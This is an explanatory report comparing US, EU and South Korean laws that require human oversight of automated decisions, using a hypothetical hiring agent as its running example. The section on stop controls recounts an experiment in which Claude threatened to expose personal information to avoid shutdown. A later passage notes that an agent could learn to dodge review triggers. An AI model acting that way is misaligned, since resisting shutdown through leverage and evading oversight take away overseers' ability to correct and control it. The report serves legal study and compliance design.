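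"Commercially reasonable" matters just as much, since it determines whether there is a review at all. The August draft listed seven factors, including the harm to the person, whether it is reversible, the cost of the review, the size of the organisation and the availability of qualified reviewers. The draft required the organisation to prove with specific evidence that a review would be unreasonable. It presumed that a review was reasonable where the decision was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. Both of its examples concerned housing, so it is unclear whether a job would count. Even without the presumption, an employer with 400 applicants would have trouble arguing that it couldn't afford to reread the files of the few who asked.

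Business groups thought the department's draft rules required too much. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with the power to override. The Chamber also asked for at least a year between the final rules and the first duties taking effect. The attorney general's office had said, more vaguely, that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapted. Consumer groups, including EPIC, asked for stronger rules at the same hearing.

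### The recruiter who reads every file

In California, if the recruiter's involvement meets the three-part definition, the software isn't automated decision-making technology and the duties attached to such technology don't apply. Colorado's test depends instead on how the output affected the decision. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that the Colorado act has no categorical exclusion for decisions that a human reviews. If a recruiter studies an application carefully but is still influenced by the agent's mark, the employer owes the applicant an explanation and, where reasonable, a review by someone else.

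Influence is difficult to prove, so the Colorado rules start by presuming it. In August the department proposed two versions of the presumption and asked the public to choose between them. Employers could rebut either one. The department chose the second, which Byte Back (2026) judged would be easier to rebut.

Its October draft presumed that an output about a person had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed the output and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw objected that this confuses correlation with causation, because a competent recruiter and an accurate tool will often agree. It is a fair point that agreement doesn't prove influence, but the employer knows what its recruiter read and for how long, and the applicant doesn't, which is a good reason to make the employer produce the evidence.

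The adopted rule, as Staney quotes it, presumes the software influenced the decision if it produces something like a score, rank or recommendation about a person and the employer reviews that output "before or during the decision-making process". The rules apply this to a hiring manager who studies work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the score, though the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the interviews and the work samples studied. A manager who just hires the first name on a ranked list has no such evidence.

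The European guidelines left it unclear how an employer might prove that its reviewers have real influence, and Colorado provides part of an answer. The employer can show that the person deciding independently analysed substantial information other than the output, and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. It can also point to occasions when it decided against the output, although having none does not by itself settle the matter.

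The order in which the recruiter sees things may therefore decide whether Colorado's law applies:

| What the recruiter does | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the applicant on the agent's mark alone | Covered | Covered |
| Sees the mark, reads the application and decides | Not covered, if the recruiter meets the three-part test | Presumed covered, but the employer can rebut this with evidence |
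| Reads the application and decides, then looks at the mark | Not covered | Probably not covered, if the decision was really complete |

The last row is an inference from the wording. It holds only if the recruiter changed no decisions after looking and the agent did not choose which applications the recruiter saw. If the agent had filtered out half of them, its output would have affected those applicants whatever the recruiter did with the rest.

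### One rejected applicant under both laws

Suppose the employer is large enough for California's rules and uses the hiring agent in Los Angeles and Denver. The job requires five years of relevant experience, and the applicant has exactly five, including the two years abroad that the agent left out of its summary. A recruiter sees the "unsuitable" mark and approves the rejection in ten seconds without opening the application.

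In Los Angeles, this recruiter's click does not count as human involvement, so the regulations apply. The applicant should have received a notice when applying. If the employer had offered an opt-out and the applicant had taken it, a recruiter would have read the application and probably avoided the mistake. If the employer offers appeals, the applicant can send proof of the two years abroad to a reviewer who can reverse the rejection. But the applicant has to suspect a mistake before appealing, and the regulations don't require the employer to volunteer its reasons. The applicant would have to request access to learn what the agent concluded and how.

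If the employer relies on the hiring exception instead, the applicant gets only access. The information obtained might still show that the agent doesn't work properly, which would undermine the exception. Making that argument would take some persistence and probably a lawyer.

In Denver, the applicant receives an explanation without having to ask for one. Under the August draft, the explanation would have to include fairly specific principal reasons, such as too little relevant experience. The applicant can then correct the record and ask for a human review.

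The timing is less satisfactory. If the employer takes all 30 days to send the explanation and the applicant asks for a review the same day, the result may not arrive until day 75. Someone else may have the job by then. The August draft required organisations to suspend an adverse outcome during the review "where possible". But few employers will keep a post open for two and a half months, so the applicant might get only an apology and an interview for the next vacancy.

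If the recruiter had instead read the whole application, noticed the mark and rejected the applicant for some other good reason, the Los Angeles applicant would have no rights under these regulations. In Denver, the employer could withhold the explanation and try to rebut the presumption, but it would need evidence of an independent review for each applicant who didn't get one. Sending all 360 explanations would often be cheaper than preparing that evidence.

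Colorado's approach also has a gap, because the bill as introduced excluded tools that only summarise or organise information for a human, as long as they produce no score, recommendation or other inference that influences the decision. Seyfarth, another law firm, lists summarisation among the functions that the August rules left out. If the agent wrote the same faulty summary, omitting two years of the applicant's career, but gave no score, the recruiter could still reject the applicant because of it, and the employer might owe no explanation.

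### Challenges to the state laws

In April 2026 xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued to stop Colorado's 2024 act, and the US Justice Department supported the suit. Colorado repealed the act a month later, but the case still affects its replacement. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement was still suspended in October. Staney describes a court order that keeps enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge rules.

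The suspension matters more than it would in California because only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's act, while California's rules can be enforced by both the privacy agency and the attorney general. Until 2030, Colorado's attorney general must also give an organisation 60 days to correct a violation before taking action, if correction is possible. The act gives individuals no new right to sue, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Applicants can still sue under existing discrimination law, whatever happens to the act.

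The repeal removed much of what xAI had challenged, including the duty of care against algorithmic discrimination. A challenge to the new act would have to focus on its notices, explanations and reviews. These requirements resemble duties that lenders have had for decades under federal credit law, which should make them easier to defend, though the court has not yet ruled on this.

Congress could override state AI laws, but it has been reluctant to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order in which he criticised Colorado's 2024 act and set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House released a legislative proposal in March 2026. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and GLACIS (2026), a compliance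 vendor, reported in June that no federal law pre-empted or paused the states' rules.

An employer in Denver therefore still has to be ready on 1 January, because the court order restrains the attorney general without cancelling the employer's duties. If the judge rules for the state, enforcement can resume two weeks later, although the attorney general would still have to give the employer 60 days to fix any violation that can be corrected.

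## The EU AI Act's duty to make oversight possible

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, starts with the company that builds the agent, whereas California and Colorado regulate employers' duties to applicants they reject. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its purpose, and software that filters job applications qualifies.

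Article 14 sets requirements for the AI system rather than for each decision made with it. A vendor can comply even if a recruiter approves 360 rejections without reading them, because the vendor only had to make proper oversight possible. An employer whose recruiter reads every file could still be using an agent that breaches Article 14, such as one that nobody can stop mid-task. The article gives rejected applicants no right to have a person review their case, so in the EU they have to rely on the GDPR for that.

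Vendors of hiring software do not have to comply yet. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but a few days before then the EU postponed it to December 2027.

### Five things an overseer must be able to do

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build these measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people who oversee the system must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

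The people overseeing an AI system must understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something goes wrong. For a hiring agent, the vendor might publish how often it misreads foreign degrees and show the recruiter overseeing it a running count of rejections by reason. If the agent wrongly rejected everyone for lacking a work permit, the recruiter could see this in the count within minutes.

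An agent's limits are harder to describe than a scoring tool's, because an agent can be good at one part of a job and bad at the next. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the example of a 2025 test in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock to demand, but repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's offices, where it gave away a PlayStation. Models have improved since, but a vendor still can't assume that an agent will behave at a customer's office as it did in the vendor's own tests.

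Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. This is weaker than a duty to prevent the bias, since people can know about it and still have it. The vendor must still meet the general duty to make oversight effective, and an on-screen warning that every recruiter ignores would be poor evidence that it has. The vendor controls only some causes of the bias. It decides whether the recruiter sees "unsuitable" before opening the application, but the employer sets the Friday deadline for all 360 files.

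The third ability is to interpret the output correctly. A recruiter who sees "suitability 62" needs to know whether this is a probability, a rank or the share of the job requirements that the applicant meets. They would also want to see which passages of the application led to the score. An agent can write a fluent explanation of why it rejected an applicant, but the recruiter has to check that explanation against the application, like the rest of the agent's output.

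In any particular situation, overseers must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse what it produces. An agent that marked an applicant "unsuitable" and then locked the record would probably fail this requirement. Reversing an output does not always undo its effects. A recruiter can restore the application, but by then the applicant may have read the rejection and accepted another job.

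Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This is easy with a scoring tool, which just stops producing scores. But if the recruiter stops the hiring agent while it is moving 15 interviews, some candidates may have lost their old slot without getting a new one. A safe state might mean that the agent finishes or cancels the booking it is working on, sends nothing else and lists what remains to be done.

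The stop control also has to work when the agent tries to avoid being stopped. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which Claude learned from a simulated company's emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the shutdown. According to In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, a law firm's summary, recital 73 of the Act calls for built-in constraints, where appropriate, that the system cannot override and that ensure it responds to human intervention. An employer is therefore safer with a control that cuts off the agent's access to email and records than with one that asks the agent to stop.

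### The two-person check

Article 14's one rule about individual decisions concerns remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, usually by comparing their faces with a database. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose data protection law allows a stadium to use cameras that check visitors against a list of banned fans, and the system finds a match. Two members of staff would each have to compare the images before anyone turned the visitor away. If the second only countersigned the first's conclusion, the check would hardly be "separate".

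The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. A mistaken match can do the most damage in these fields because it may lead to an arrest. Article 26 partly fills this gap by prohibiting police who use such a system on recorded material from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on its output.

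### What the employer has to do

The vendor's design only helps if the employer assigns oversight to someone who can do it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the employer, as the deployer, to follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer can otherwise organise its staff as it likes.

"Support" is the least specific of these words, but it may matter most, because even a recruiter with excellent training and full authority can't oversee 1,680 actions in a spare half-hour. Article 26 sets no minimum time or maximum workload, so an employer would have to justify its staffing by the risks and the vendor's instructions.

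This duty is stricter than the Act's general rule on AI literacy, which the EU relaxed in July 2026. Under that rule, employers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system have the "necessary" competence.

The employer must also monitor the agent in use. If the employer has reason to think that the agent may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the agent. It must also inform the vendor or distributor and the market surveillance authority, which is the regulator for products on sale. The work-permit error could count as such a danger if it shut out a whole group of applicants. The employer could not then simply correct the 20 rejections that came to light and keep using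 the agent.

Employers must keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. They must tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, and they must inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. These notices give people much less than Colorado's do, because Article 26 does not require the employer to explain the result or offer a review.

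Providers and deployers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

### How an agent becomes high-risk

The Act does not define "agent", and an agent's technical design does not make it high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies common agents by their field, their actions and the people whose rights they affect. Two agents that run on the same model and use the same email software can be subject to quite different duties.

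| Agent | What it does | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Screens CVs, ranks candidates and drafts rejections | Yes |
| Customer service | Answers questions and processes refunds | No |
| The same customer service agent | Helps decide whether a customer is creditworthy | Yes |

Article 14 does not apply to the refund agent, though its provider still has to make sure that customers know they are dealing with AI. The company's own losses don't affect the classification, even though a mistaken refund may cost it more than a mistaken rejection. Hiring and credit appear in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, because of how they can affect applicants.

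Annex III has an exception for systems that do not pose a significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. An agent that only books interviews for candidates the recruiter has already chosen might qualify. The hiring agent would not, because the exception never covers a system that profiles people, and assessing applicants is profiling.

Many agents have more than one use. An office assistant can draft invoices and rank job applicants, and its vendor may not know about either. In draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, which Gardhouse and colleagues discuss, the Commission proposed treating such general-purpose systems as high-risk unless the provider excludes high-risk uses in all its materials, including contracts and instructions. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's other materials indicated that those uses were feasible and foreseeable.

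If the vendor properly excludes hiring and an employer uses the assistant for hiring anyway, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. A single prompt asking the assistant to rank applicants could be enough. The employer then has to meet Article 14 itself, with software it didn't design. The original vendor would normally have to hand over documentation and give technical access, but not if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

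### New dates and unfinished guidance

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply. The two articles now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems on the Annex III list, including hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, or safety components of such products. The legislators attributed the delay to late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

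The Act's rules for products may still change. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws protect people at least as well as the Act, and it can limit requirements such as Article 14 for those products. The Act's main regime no longer covers machinery, and the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law.

Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect get more time. If a vendor launches its hiring agent in November 2027, the rules will not apply to it until the vendor significantly changes its design. The vendor could still sell new copies of the unchanged agent in 2029. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The extra time gives private employers an odd incentive to prefer an old agent, although few vendors will want to leave an agent's design unchanged for years. The preamble to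 the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", roughly one that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment and that affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. Replacing the underlying model could well qualify.

The delay was meant to allow time for technical standards. Once the Commission lists a standard for the Act in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Until early 2026, the draft on human oversight was part of prEN 18229-1, and older guidance still cites that number, including the interim guideline on human oversight that Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), issued while waiting for the standards. By May, the version of prEN 18229-1 that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC sent out for comment, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covered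 only logging.

A separate draft standard, prEN 18229-3, now covers human oversight. The German standards institute, DIN, released its edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August and accepted comments until 7 October. The draft's table of contents is more specific than Article 14. It lists separate clauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs and for moving to a safe state. Other clauses cover overload, testing for automation bias, and the independence of the people who check biometric matches.

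The draft could become a standard fairly quickly. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let some AI standards skip the formal vote if the comment stage went well, and to deal with the comments in the next version. According to Nannini and colleagues, the decision covered the six most delayed drafts, but it is unclear whether it also covers prEN 18229-3, which became a separate document later. If it does, the first published version could contain faults reviewers have already pointed out. Until the Commission lists a final version, a vendor that follows the draft gets no presumption of compliance.

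The Commission also has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which would cover both the vendor's design and the employer's staffing. The July regulation set no deadline for them. It mentions "Agentic AI" once, under "emerging AI technologies" in a list of codes for the organisations that certify AI systems, which gives a vendor little help in deciding how a recruiter should oversee an agent.

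### Whether agents can comply

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's approach to oversight seems ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people. They argue that Article 14 fits software whose behaviour a person can follow in real time and whose actions a person can halt or reverse. The hiring agent could finish its 1,680 actions before the recruiter had read ten applications, and the recruiter could not unsend its emails.

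Article 14 is more flexible than this objection suggests. It requires that people be able to oversee the system "during the period in which" it is in use, but it doesn't require them to watch every step. Counting rejections by reason and sending an alert when the pattern changes might be enough to monitor the agent's summaries. The draft standard also supports this reading, with clauses on retrospective review and on cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible.

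Irreversible actions are harder to reconcile with Article 14. The overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output. If an action can't be reversed, the overseer must be able to refuse it before it takes effect. For this reason, the EDPS regards live oversight as potentially the most consequential kind. A vendor could comply by holding rejection emails until a person approves them, while letting the agent read and summarise at full speed. Article 14 therefore rules out some agent designs, but it does not make oversight of agents impossible.

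The objection is stronger on timing. Article 14 requires the provider to identify the oversight measures before putting the system on the market. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that some risks arise only after someone connects the model to particular tools in a particular workplace. A vendor that tested its agent with a calendar and an email account can't have designed oversight for the payroll system an employer later adds. The vendor could restrict the agent to tools it has tested, but customers often buy an agent because it can use whatever tools they have.

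Nannini and colleagues raise the problem of behavioural drift. An agent that keeps notes and adapts to feedback may come to behave differently even though nobody has changed its code. Suppose recruiters often overrule the hiring agent when it recommends career changers. The agent starts to reject them, and no log records when or why. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements.

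The Act's text supports this conclusion. A recruiter cannot understand a system's limits if they have changed, and the instructions the vendor wrote in January no longer describe the system. Nobody can tell whether the drift is a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment. But the conclusion depends heavily on the drift being untraceable. The vendor could switch off the agent's memory, save dated copies of it, or run the same 100 test applications every week and compare the results. The agent might still change, but people could see the change and decide what to do about it.

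Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, suggest a way to avoid some of these difficulties. They argue that approving each action defeats the purpose of having an agent, while reviewing overall patterns often comes too late to prevent harm. They therefore propose that the person in charge write down the agent's rules, constraints and values before it starts, along with the conditions under which it must ask for help. The agent works within these limits, and afterwards the person inspects the logs and the agent's reasons for its choices, then revises the limits. In their example, a secretary agent answers dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group and passes on only those that need her attention.

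One condition for the hiring agent might be to stop and call the recruiter after 20 consecutive rejections for the same reason. The work-permit error would then affect 20 applicants instead of all 400. The limit would not help the applicant whose summary left out two years abroad, because nobody had thought to write a rule about such omissions. An agent could also learn to avoid whatever triggers a review, a form of the oversight evasion that Nannini and colleagues warn about. Software outside the model should therefore count the rejections.

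Baum and colleagues call their approach "arguably in line with Article 14". Limits do count towards the oversight the article requires, since it lets providers build oversight measures into the system, and the constraints in recital 73 are limits set in advance. But people must also be able to override the system in any particular situation and to stop it, and a limit set in advance doesn't let them do either. Baum and colleagues accept this, since they present limits as a complement to live intervention. Their paper gives an employer good reasons to check fewer of the agent's actions, but not to run the agent without anyone who can step in. Limits also do not turn the agent's rejections into human decisions under the GDPR.

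### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea already has a comparable duty in its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. This duty is separate from the right to refuse automated decisions in the country's data protection law. Article 34 of the Act requires businesses that provide "high-impact" AI, or products and services that use it, to have people manage and supervise the AI. They must also plan for risks, protect users, keep documents that show what they did and, as far as technically feasible, explain the system's results.

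Article 2 of South Korea's AI Basic Act defines high-impact AI to include systems that make judgements with a significant effect on people's rights and duties, such as in hiring and loan screening. The hiring agent would therefore probably qualify in South Korea as well as in the EU.

Unlike Article 14, the Korean statute does not list what an overseer must be able to do, and it leaves the details to a presidential decree. Its supervision duty falls on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. A company that only receives such a product is a "user", so an employer that buys a hiring agent for its own vacancies appears to have no duty under Article 34. The EU Act would require that employer to provide a competent overseer.

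The penalties are small too. The government can order a business to correct a breach, and the fine for disobeying is at most 30 million won (less than €20,000). When the law took effect, the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. A vendor that sells the same agent in both markets has more reason to design it around Article 14, even though the Korean duty came into force almost two years earlier.

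## Decisions and powers that the law reserves to a person

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to step in, but it mostly lets the software act first. A few other laws bar software from making certain decisions at all, or require that a person hold a particular power while the software runs. These laws cover workers' accounts and jobs, medical treatment, and financial trading.

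| Rule | Who must act | On what | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive, Article 10(5) | A human being | Restricting, suspending or ending a platform worker's account or contract | Before the restriction starts | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| California SB 947 | A person who corroborates the software's output | Discipline or dismissal based mainly on software | Before the employer uses the output, from July 2027 | $500 per violation |
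| California SB 1120 | A physician or other competent licensed professional | Denying, delaying or changing care as not medically necessary | Usually within five business days, or 72 hours if urgent | Administrative penalties; a health plan's wilful violation is a crime |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | Staff able to cancel all orders | Orders not yet executed | Immediately, in an emergency | National maximum of at least €5 million or 10% of turnover |
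| US market access rule | The broker, which sets the limits | Orders sent to an exchange | Before each order goes out | Set case by case |

None of these rules covers the hiring agent's 360 rejections. Lawmakers have been more willing to require a human decision for ending someone's work than for rejecting a job applicant.

### Closing a worker's account

*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, applies to companies that organise paid work through an app or website, such as delivery and ride-hailing firms. Article 10(5) requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or any other equally harmful decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this rule has no exceptions for consent or contracts. It also protects self-employed workers.

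On a literal reading, the rule applies even in emergencies. The article covers restrictions as well as closures, so if software flags at 3 a.m. that a thief may be using a courier's account, the platform can't let the software freeze the account and needs a person on duty to decide.

Article 10(5) doesn't specify what that person has to do. A platform could argue that an employee who clicks "confirm" has taken the decision, much as Uber argued in Amsterdam. Article 10(2) makes this argument harder because it requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee automated decisions effectively, with the competence, training and authority to override those decisions. The platform may not dismiss or discipline staff for overriding a decision.

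Article 11 adds rights that apply even if the software only supported a human's decision. The platform must give a suspended worker written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect and provide a contact person who can discuss them. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. Some self-employed people who sell services to consumers through a platform fall outside Article 11, though Article 10(5) still covers them.

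If a suspension infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks "of the adoption of the decision", or pay compensation if it can't. This deadline is hard to reconcile with the time allowed for a review. A driver who asks for a review on day 10 is entitled to a reply by day 24, but the platform apparently had to correct the suspension by day 14.

Some evidence suggests that platforms often suspend the wrong people. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of that group, or about one respondent in seven, were later cleared of wrongdoing. The workers reported this themselves and may not always have known whether software made the decision, but even half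 that rate would be high for a decision that stops someone's income.

Most workers in the EU can't yet rely on the directive. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia put it into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia already met parts of the directive. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight states without a published draft, including Germany and Denmark.

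Until Germany passes a law implementing the directive, a suspended driver in Berlin generally can't enforce Article 10(5) against a private platform, because a directive by itself binds only states. The driver can still use Article 22 of the GDPR, which is a serious alternative. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that in 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed.

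### Dismissal and discipline in California

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, a month after the legislature passed it. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes SB 947 as the first such law in the United States.

Newsom had vetoed SB 947's predecessor, SB 7, in October 2025. That bill would have made employers notify workers about software used in a wide range of employment decisions. HR Dive reports that he complained of "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also thought the restrictions might stop employers from using software to reward good staff, and pointed to the state's forthcoming privacy regulations. SB 947 requires employers to notify employees only when they discipline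 or dismiss them relying mainly on software.

The legislature narrowed the new bill further. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators replaced "worker" with "employee", dropped references to account deactivation, and removed workers' right to sue for damages. The law therefore probably leaves out many of the app drivers whom the EU directive protects.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies "primarily" on one, it must have a person corroborate the decision. That person can use the data behind the output, or other information such as a manager's evaluation, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use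 it for the decision.

One weakness of the statute is that it lets the reviewer use the same data as the software. Suppose software recommends dismissing a call-centre worker who handled half as many calls as colleagues, and the call log doesn't show that the worker was on approved leave for two weeks. A reviewer who only checks the recommendation against the log will miss the mistake, because the numbers match, but will find it by asking the worker's manager. The statute lets the employer choose either method and sets no standard for the reviewer's training, authority or independence.

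"Primarily" has no definition either. An employer that uses the software's output as one factor among several doesn't have to corroborate it or notify the employee. If the case reaches a court or the labour commissioner, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. But this burden arises only once someone has shown that the employer used software for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision". "Deactivation" seems to be left over from the earlier drafts, and a literal reading would leave out dismissals. A court may well treat this as a drafting mistake, but employers could argue for the literal reading.

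Enforcement is also modest. Only the labour commissioner and public prosecutors can bring cases. If each dismissal counted as one violation, an employer that dismissed 40 people relying solely on software would face civil penalties of $20,000. The statute also mentions injunctions and punitive damages, which may worry a large employer more. A union and an employer can opt out of the law if their agreement says so clearly and includes its own protections for employees against algorithmic management.

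### Refusals of medical care

In the United States, a doctor often needs an insurer's approval before treating a patient, and the insurer can refuse if it considers the treatment medically unnecessary. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care on this ground. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

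This is a mandatory gate, meaning an approval gate that applies to every action in a category, whatever the system's confidence level. Even if the insurer's software gives a 99.9% probability that a scan is unnecessary, a clinician must decide.

The prohibition does not mention approvals, so an insurer can apparently let software approve simple requests immediately, although another sentence in the statute reserves any "determination of medical necessity" to a professional. Suppose the software approves 8,500 of 10,000 requests and passes the other 1,500 to clinicians, who spend ten minutes on each. The clinicians need 250 hours, compared with almost 1,670 if they had to read every request. Patients get simple treatments sooner, and the insurer bears the cost of any mistaken approvals.

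Other states set different limits. A 2025 Texas law, SB 815, prohibits insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". Nebraska prohibits only denials for which AI is the sole basis. Using software to draft a denial for a physician to consider would therefore be fairly safe in Nebraska but risky in Texas. Arizona regulates the physician instead. An insurer's medical director must review each denial individually and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, which would include software.

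These laws have two large gaps. State insurance law generally can't regulate health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans insured through work. SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review, and some insurers' doctors have signed denials within seconds.

California has since extended the idea from insurers to hospitals and clinics. Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, reports that one of the laws Newsom signed in autumn 2026 keeps licensed health workers as the decision-makers in clinical settings.

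### Trading at machine speed

Trading firms use software that decides the timing, price and size of orders, sometimes thousands of times a second. EU and US regulators require firms to set limits beforehand and monitor what the software does. They do not require a person to approve each order, which would be impossible at that speed.

In the EU, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms to limit the price and size of every order and the number of messages their systems send. Firms must also count how many times each strategy has run. Staff are on the loop until the count reaches a set limit. The system then switches itself off, which puts staff in the loop because a designated member must turn it on again.

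The trader in charge and independent risk staff must monitor the trading in real time, with alerts that arrive within five seconds of a problem. The firm also needs "kill functionality", a control that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every market. Compliance staff must have access to it or be able, at any time, to reach someone who does.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule in 2010. The rule requires a broker's systems to reject orders that exceed preset credit, price or size limits before the orders reach an exchange, and surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades. The rule does not explicitly require a button that cancels all orders, but exchanges offer such controls, and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, has advised firms to be able to disable a faulty algorithm quickly.

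A trading failure at Knight Capital, an American broker, showed in 2012 why the limits have to be automatic. Knight had installed new trading software on only seven of its eight servers, and on 1 August the eighth started running obsolete code. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight's system sent more than 4 million orders in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Checking them at five seconds each would have taken a person more than 5,500 hours.

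Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares ended up, but hadn't connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. Its positions grew to about $6.65 billion, an average of $2.5 million a second, so a working limit could have stopped the system almost immediately. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them. The company lost more than $460 million, and the SEC fined it $12 million.

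A limit also has to be one that people can't click past. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion outright. For the rest, the trader got a pop-up containing 711 warnings and could dismiss it without scrolling through them. An algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024.

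### What limits can do for a fast agent

A company could supervise a purchasing agent much as it would supervise a trading algorithm. Suppose the agent places ten orders a minute, each worth up to €200, and its supervisor takes 15 minutes to notice a fault. By then the agent could have spent €30,000. If software outside the agent blocks all spending above €5,000 in any hour, the company can lose at most €5,000 in that time. To get similar protection by approving each order, the supervisor would have to judge one every six seconds all day.

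Spending limits work here because every order has a price. Software can add up the prices and stop the agent at €5,000 without having to identify which orders were mistakes. The company can also cancel any orders its suppliers haven't yet accepted.

Limits are much less help to a person whom an agent wrongly refuses. Suppose the hiring agent is wrong about 7 of the 360 applicants it rejects, each for a different reason. The number of rejections looks normal, so the agent never reaches a limit. If the recruiter stops the agent anyway, the other 353 rejections are delayed too, and the recruiter still doesn't know which seven are wrong.

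Stock exchanges can find mistakes more easily, because a bad trade often has a strange price. After Knight's failure, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in six stocks made at prices at least 30% away from the opening price. A mistaken rejection has no comparable sign, so somebody has to read the application to find it, either before the rejection goes out or after the applicant complains.

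A delivery platform needs both kinds of control. Its software can assign thousands of deliveries an hour, within limits on distance and working time, while a supervisor monitors it and can stop it. If the software also proposes to suspend a courier for fraud, the Platform Work Directive requires the platform to wait for a person to decide, even if all the limits are working.

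## How companies supervise agents voluntarily

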